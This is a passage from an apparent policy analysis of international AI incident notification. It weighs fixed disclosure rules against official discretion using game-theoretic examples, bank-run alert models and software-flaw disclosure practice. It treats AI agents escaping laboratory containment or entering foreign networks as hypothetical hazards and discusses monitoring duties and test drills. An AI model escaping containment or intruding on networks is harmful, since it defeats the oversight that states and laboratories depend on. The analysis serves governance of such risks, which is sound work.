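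If the sender who wants calm has 60 hazardous weeks in 100 and reports every hazard on a list that covers 75 percent of them, it reports in 45 weeks and stays silent in 55, of which 15 are hazardous. A silent week then has a 27 percent chance of being hazardous, well below the 50 percent at which the receiver acts. If new kinds of incident reduce the list's coverage by a fifth each year, coverage falls to 60 percent, then 48, 38 and 31. By the fourth year, a silent week is slightly more likely to be hazardous than safe, but a receiver that hasn't noticed the drop in coverage will still be reassured by silence.

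But discretion doesn't guarantee a warning about something new. China was free to report SARS under the old health regulations in 2002, but took 87 days to do so. A better remedy is to revise the list on a fixed schedule. Officials who add a trigger when no incident is under way don't know which future incident it will cover, so they have less reason to shape it to suit themselves. The revisions would have to be frequent. Kydland and Prescott suggest that changes to monetary and fiscal rules could take effect after two years, but in that time this list's coverage would drop from 75 to 48 percent.

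A catch-all trigger, such as "any other dangerous event", would keep the list from going out of date. But it would also bring back the judgement that the list was meant to remove, as the four questions in the health regulations do.

### Notices that help attackers

Suppose an AI agent escapes through a flaw in widely used software. If the sender describes the flaw at once, the receiver's hackers can use it against every computer that still has it, including the sender's own. People who look for software flaws face the same danger. In coordinated disclosure, they tell the software's developer privately, and both keep the flaw secret while the developer prepares a repair. The right delay depends on how hard the repair is and whether attackers already know about the flaw, so choosing it seems to call for judgement.

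Some of the best-known finders of software flaws use fixed deadlines. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days to repair a flaw, or 7 if attackers are already exploiting it. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never repairing it, and a state that controls the repair could keep the flaw secret from its rival in the same way. In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the product and the deadline but gives no technical details.

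An incident notice can likewise leave out the technical account until the repair is finished, and a treaty could set a date by which the account is due even without a repair. Delaying the whole notice would be much worse, because a receiver that had heard nothing could not rule out a recent incident. Under a 30-day rule, it could rule out only incidents more than a month old, and an attack as short as the three-day one on Hugging Face could end weeks before the notice was due.

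Warning a rival state about an AI incident is not quite like reporting a software flaw to its developer, because the developer can repair the flaw, whereas the rival is both a possible victim and a possible attacker. If the flaw is in the sender's own containment system, the receiver can usually protect its networks without knowing the details. If it is in software that both countries use, the sender should tell the developer straight away. Sometimes, though, even a notice without details would help a skilled attacker find the flaw, and in those cases an official's judgement may be better than any disclosure deadline.

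### Notices that cause panic

A true notice can do harm if people react to one another. After news of an escaped AI agent, investors might sell and companies might cut their links to the affected country, mainly because each expected the others to do so. An official with discretion could wait for a calmer moment. Basak and Zhou offer the best reply, since a promised alert removes the panic in their model.

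In the simplest example, two players each decide whether to abandon an institution, such as a bank. The bank may be sound, doomed or fragile, and a fragile bank fails if either player leaves. A player who leaves at once gets 1. One who stays to the end gets 2 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. One who waits and leaves later gets 1, minus a small cost of delay if the bank fails.

Suppose the bank has a 10 percent chance of being sound, a 10 percent chance of being doomed and an 80 percent chance of being fragile. Both players might stay, or both might leave just because each expects the other to. Announcing at the start that the bank isn't doomed doesn't help, because a fragile bank can still fail if each player fears the other will leave.

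Now let a regulator promise an alert, before the players' second chance to leave, if failure has become certain. The alert goes out if the bank was doomed from the start, or if it was fragile and somebody has already left. This changes the players' reasoning in two steps:

1. A player who plans to leave later whatever the regulator announces would do better to leave now, and staying after an alert means losing everything. The only sensible plans are therefore to leave at once or to wait and follow the alert.
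2. Suppose a player is certain that the other will leave at once. Waiting still pays 2 if the bank is sound, and 1 minus the cost of delay otherwise. If that cost is 0.05, the average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.055, which beats the 1 from leaving.

Since waiting is better even in this worst case, both players wait and the fragile bank survives. The argument works if the loss from delay is less than g/(1 − g), where g is the chance that the bank is sound. Here the limit is about 0.11, so the alert has to come quickly.

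The players must also be unsure whether the bank is sound. If they knew it wasn't, a player who expected the other to leave would gain nothing by waiting. Basak and Zhou prove a similar result for many players with private information, and they compare the alert to the stress tests that US regulators announced in February 2009 and published in May. They cite several studies that found those tests effective, though much else changed for American banks in the same months.

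Some AI incidents wouldn't fit the model. If disaster can strike as soon as anyone makes the first move, even a short wait may be too dangerous, and a government that fears an attack on its nuclear command network could be in that position. The model also assumes that leaving is irreversible, but a country can reconnect its data centres. Basak and Zhou point out that players who can reverse their decision might leave first and return only if there is no alert, and that this rush could set off the alert. A mistaken alert would also make everyone leave, which might cause the disaster it predicted.

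A larger difference between the model and a disclosure rule is that the regulator's alert means disaster is now inevitable, whereas an incident notice may concern an intrusion that engineers can contain. Investors who read such a notice learn something closer to "the bank may be fragile", which doesn't stop a panic. The sender would also have to promise a prompt second message if the incident got out of control, so that people had a reason to wait. Governments can avoid much of the problem by keeping the first notice confidential, if they can prevent leaks.

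Basak and Zhou note that a regulator who cares only about averting disaster needs no advance commitment, because it would never want to send a false alert or withhold a true one. It may need commitment if it also wants to delay or limit the rush once disaster is certain. A government probably wants this if the rush would hurt its own companies.

### The incentive not to look

A duty to report AI incidents can give a government a reason not to look for them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory. The government loses 2 units by searching for it. Finding an escaped agent early prevents 25 units of damage at home, but the government loses 30 units in embarrassment and sanctions if it notifies the rival.

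In this example, a binding duty to report is worse for everybody than discretion. With discretion, the government can search and keep quiet about what it finds, so searching gains it 0.2 × 25 − 2 = 3 on average. Under the duty, searching would gain it 0.2 × (25 − 30) − 2 = −3, so it doesn't search. The rival hears nothing in either case, but the agent stays uncontained for longer under the duty.

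In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they learn about the things they sell, but that buyers may need the freedom to keep silent because otherwise they would have too little reason to investigate. A government reporting on its own agents is more like a seller, while one studying its rival's systems is more like a buyer and might study them less if it had to share every discovery.

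Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, explain that the result for sellers depends on both sides starting with the same information. In their example, a homeowner suspects there is water under her house. If she had to disclose a surveyor's findings, she might not hire one, because without a survey buyers can't distinguish her house from better ones. By the same logic, the laboratories with the most reason to suspect an escape could search least.

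*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) concludes that companies learn more about the dangers of their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can publish good results and suppress bad ones. Voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society, even though customers never see the bad results. Discretion would encourage much less extra searching by states. A company can prove that its product is safe, but a state's clean search doesn't prove to a rival that no AI agent has escaped.

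The obvious remedy is a duty to monitor. In the example, the government will search only if it expects to lose more than 3 by not searching. If inspectors would catch a failure to search one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 12. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be desirable if regulators could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. A laboratory could likewise monitor only the network connection named in a treaty.

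Drills would make evasion harder. A joint technical office could release harmless test programs inside a laboratory's network at random times and count how many the laboratory detected. This would test whether the monitoring works, and drills can be frequent enough to produce useful statistics, unlike real incidents. However, the laboratory would have to let outsiders into its systems, which is a serious objection when the states are rivals.

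The receiver can also encourage searching by punishing less. If it promised not to sanction promptly reported accidents, and the sender's loss from a notice fell from 30 to below 15, the sender in the example would search even without a penalty.

### A minimum rule with room for judgement

A treaty can also combine disclosure rules with case-by-case judgement. The 1986 nuclear convention, for example, requires notices of listed events and leaves officials free to warn about anything else.

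In the hazard game, 20 weeks in 100 are hazardous. Suppose that 12 of these hazards are on the list and that the sender always obeys the rule. The receiver can then be certain of a hazard when a required notice arrives. If nobody sends extra warnings, silence lowers the probability of a hazard from 20 to 9 percent, because it rules out the listed hazards but not the other 8.

An extra warning is cheap talk again, and it is now harder to believe than it would have been without the rule. The listed hazards already have their own notices, so only 8 of the other 88 weeks are hazardous. Suppose that on any day the officials are either candid, and warn only of real hazards, or alarmist, and warn regardless. The receiver's probability of a hazard after a warning is then:

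| Chance that officials are candid | Warning when there is no rule | Extra warning on top of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 71% | 50% |

Without a rule, the receiver would act on a warning if it thought the officials were candid at least 75 percent of the time, but the rule raises that threshold to 90 percent for warnings beyond those it requires.

The receiver still does at least as well under the mixed system. At 75 percent candour and with no rule, acting on warnings gains it nothing, and it loses an average of 20 a week. Under the mixed system it can act on the 12 required notices and ignore the rest, which reduces its average loss to 14. Above 90 percent candour, the two systems give it the same result. So when the sender is fairly trustworthy, the case for pure discretion depends on the other drawbacks of a rule, such as exposing flaws or discouraging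 searches.

A discretionary warning can gain credibility if the sender accepts the same obligations that the rule attaches to required notices. For example, the sender could include the same kind of logs and agree to confirm or withdraw the warning by the same deadline. This would be awkward for an alarmist, who would have to keep withdrawing warnings. A good record of required notices helps less, because it shows that the sender obeys clear triggers but not how it behaves when it has a choice.

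When a state badly wants its rival to stay calm, its extra warnings don't need a precommitted rule to be credible, because the rival has little reason to suspect exaggeration.

Misusing extra warnings damages the rule if the receiver can't tell them from required notices. Suppose officials send 12 required notices, all true, and 33 extra warnings in the same form, of which 8 are true and 25 false. Only 20 of the 45 messages are then true, or 44 percent, so a receiver that acts only on messages with at least a 50 percent chance of being true ignores them all, including the required ones. Each message should therefore state which trigger it falls under, or that it falls under none.

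Officials might label their report of a listed event as voluntary to avoid the deadline and the required evidence. If the receiving state accepts this, it can no longer be sure which events it can rule out when it receives no report. The treaty should count a mislabelled notice as a breach even when the information in it is true.

### Which conditions favour which system?

| | A rule works better if | Judgement works better if |
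|---|---|---|
| Listing events | Drafters can describe the event so that two people with the same records would agree | The danger is new, or builds up from many small events |
| Conflict of interest | The sender often wants a reaction that the facts don't justify | Both states want the same response to the same facts |
| Speed of harm | Damage spreads in hours or days | There is time to investigate and repair before anyone else is at risk |
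| Evidence | The sender can't prove its claim, especially a claim that nothing happened | The sender can safely show evidence that the receiver can check |

The conflict of interest mainly affects whether the receiver believes a message, but it doesn't determine whether officials send one. India and Pakistan both wanted to avoid a war over the stray missile of 2022, but India still took two days to explain it. When harm spreads quickly, a rule can be useful even between states that trust each other, because officials don't have to agree on whether to call the other state.

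Unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a foreign network is a good candidate for a rule. Drafters can define it, the damage can spread within days, and no government can prove that it hasn't happened. The hardest case is a danger that spreads quickly and that nobody can describe in advance, because officials have no trigger to follow and little time to think. The best arrangement may be a broad trigger for a provisional notice, and a precaution that burdens the receiver so little that it can tolerate many false alarms.

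Case-by-case judgement suits situations where a laboratory discovers, during testing, that its latest model has a dangerous ability nobody had thought to list in the rule. If the model is still securely contained, officials have time to consider what a warning would reveal. They may also be able to give the other government the test without the model, so that it can test its own country's systems.
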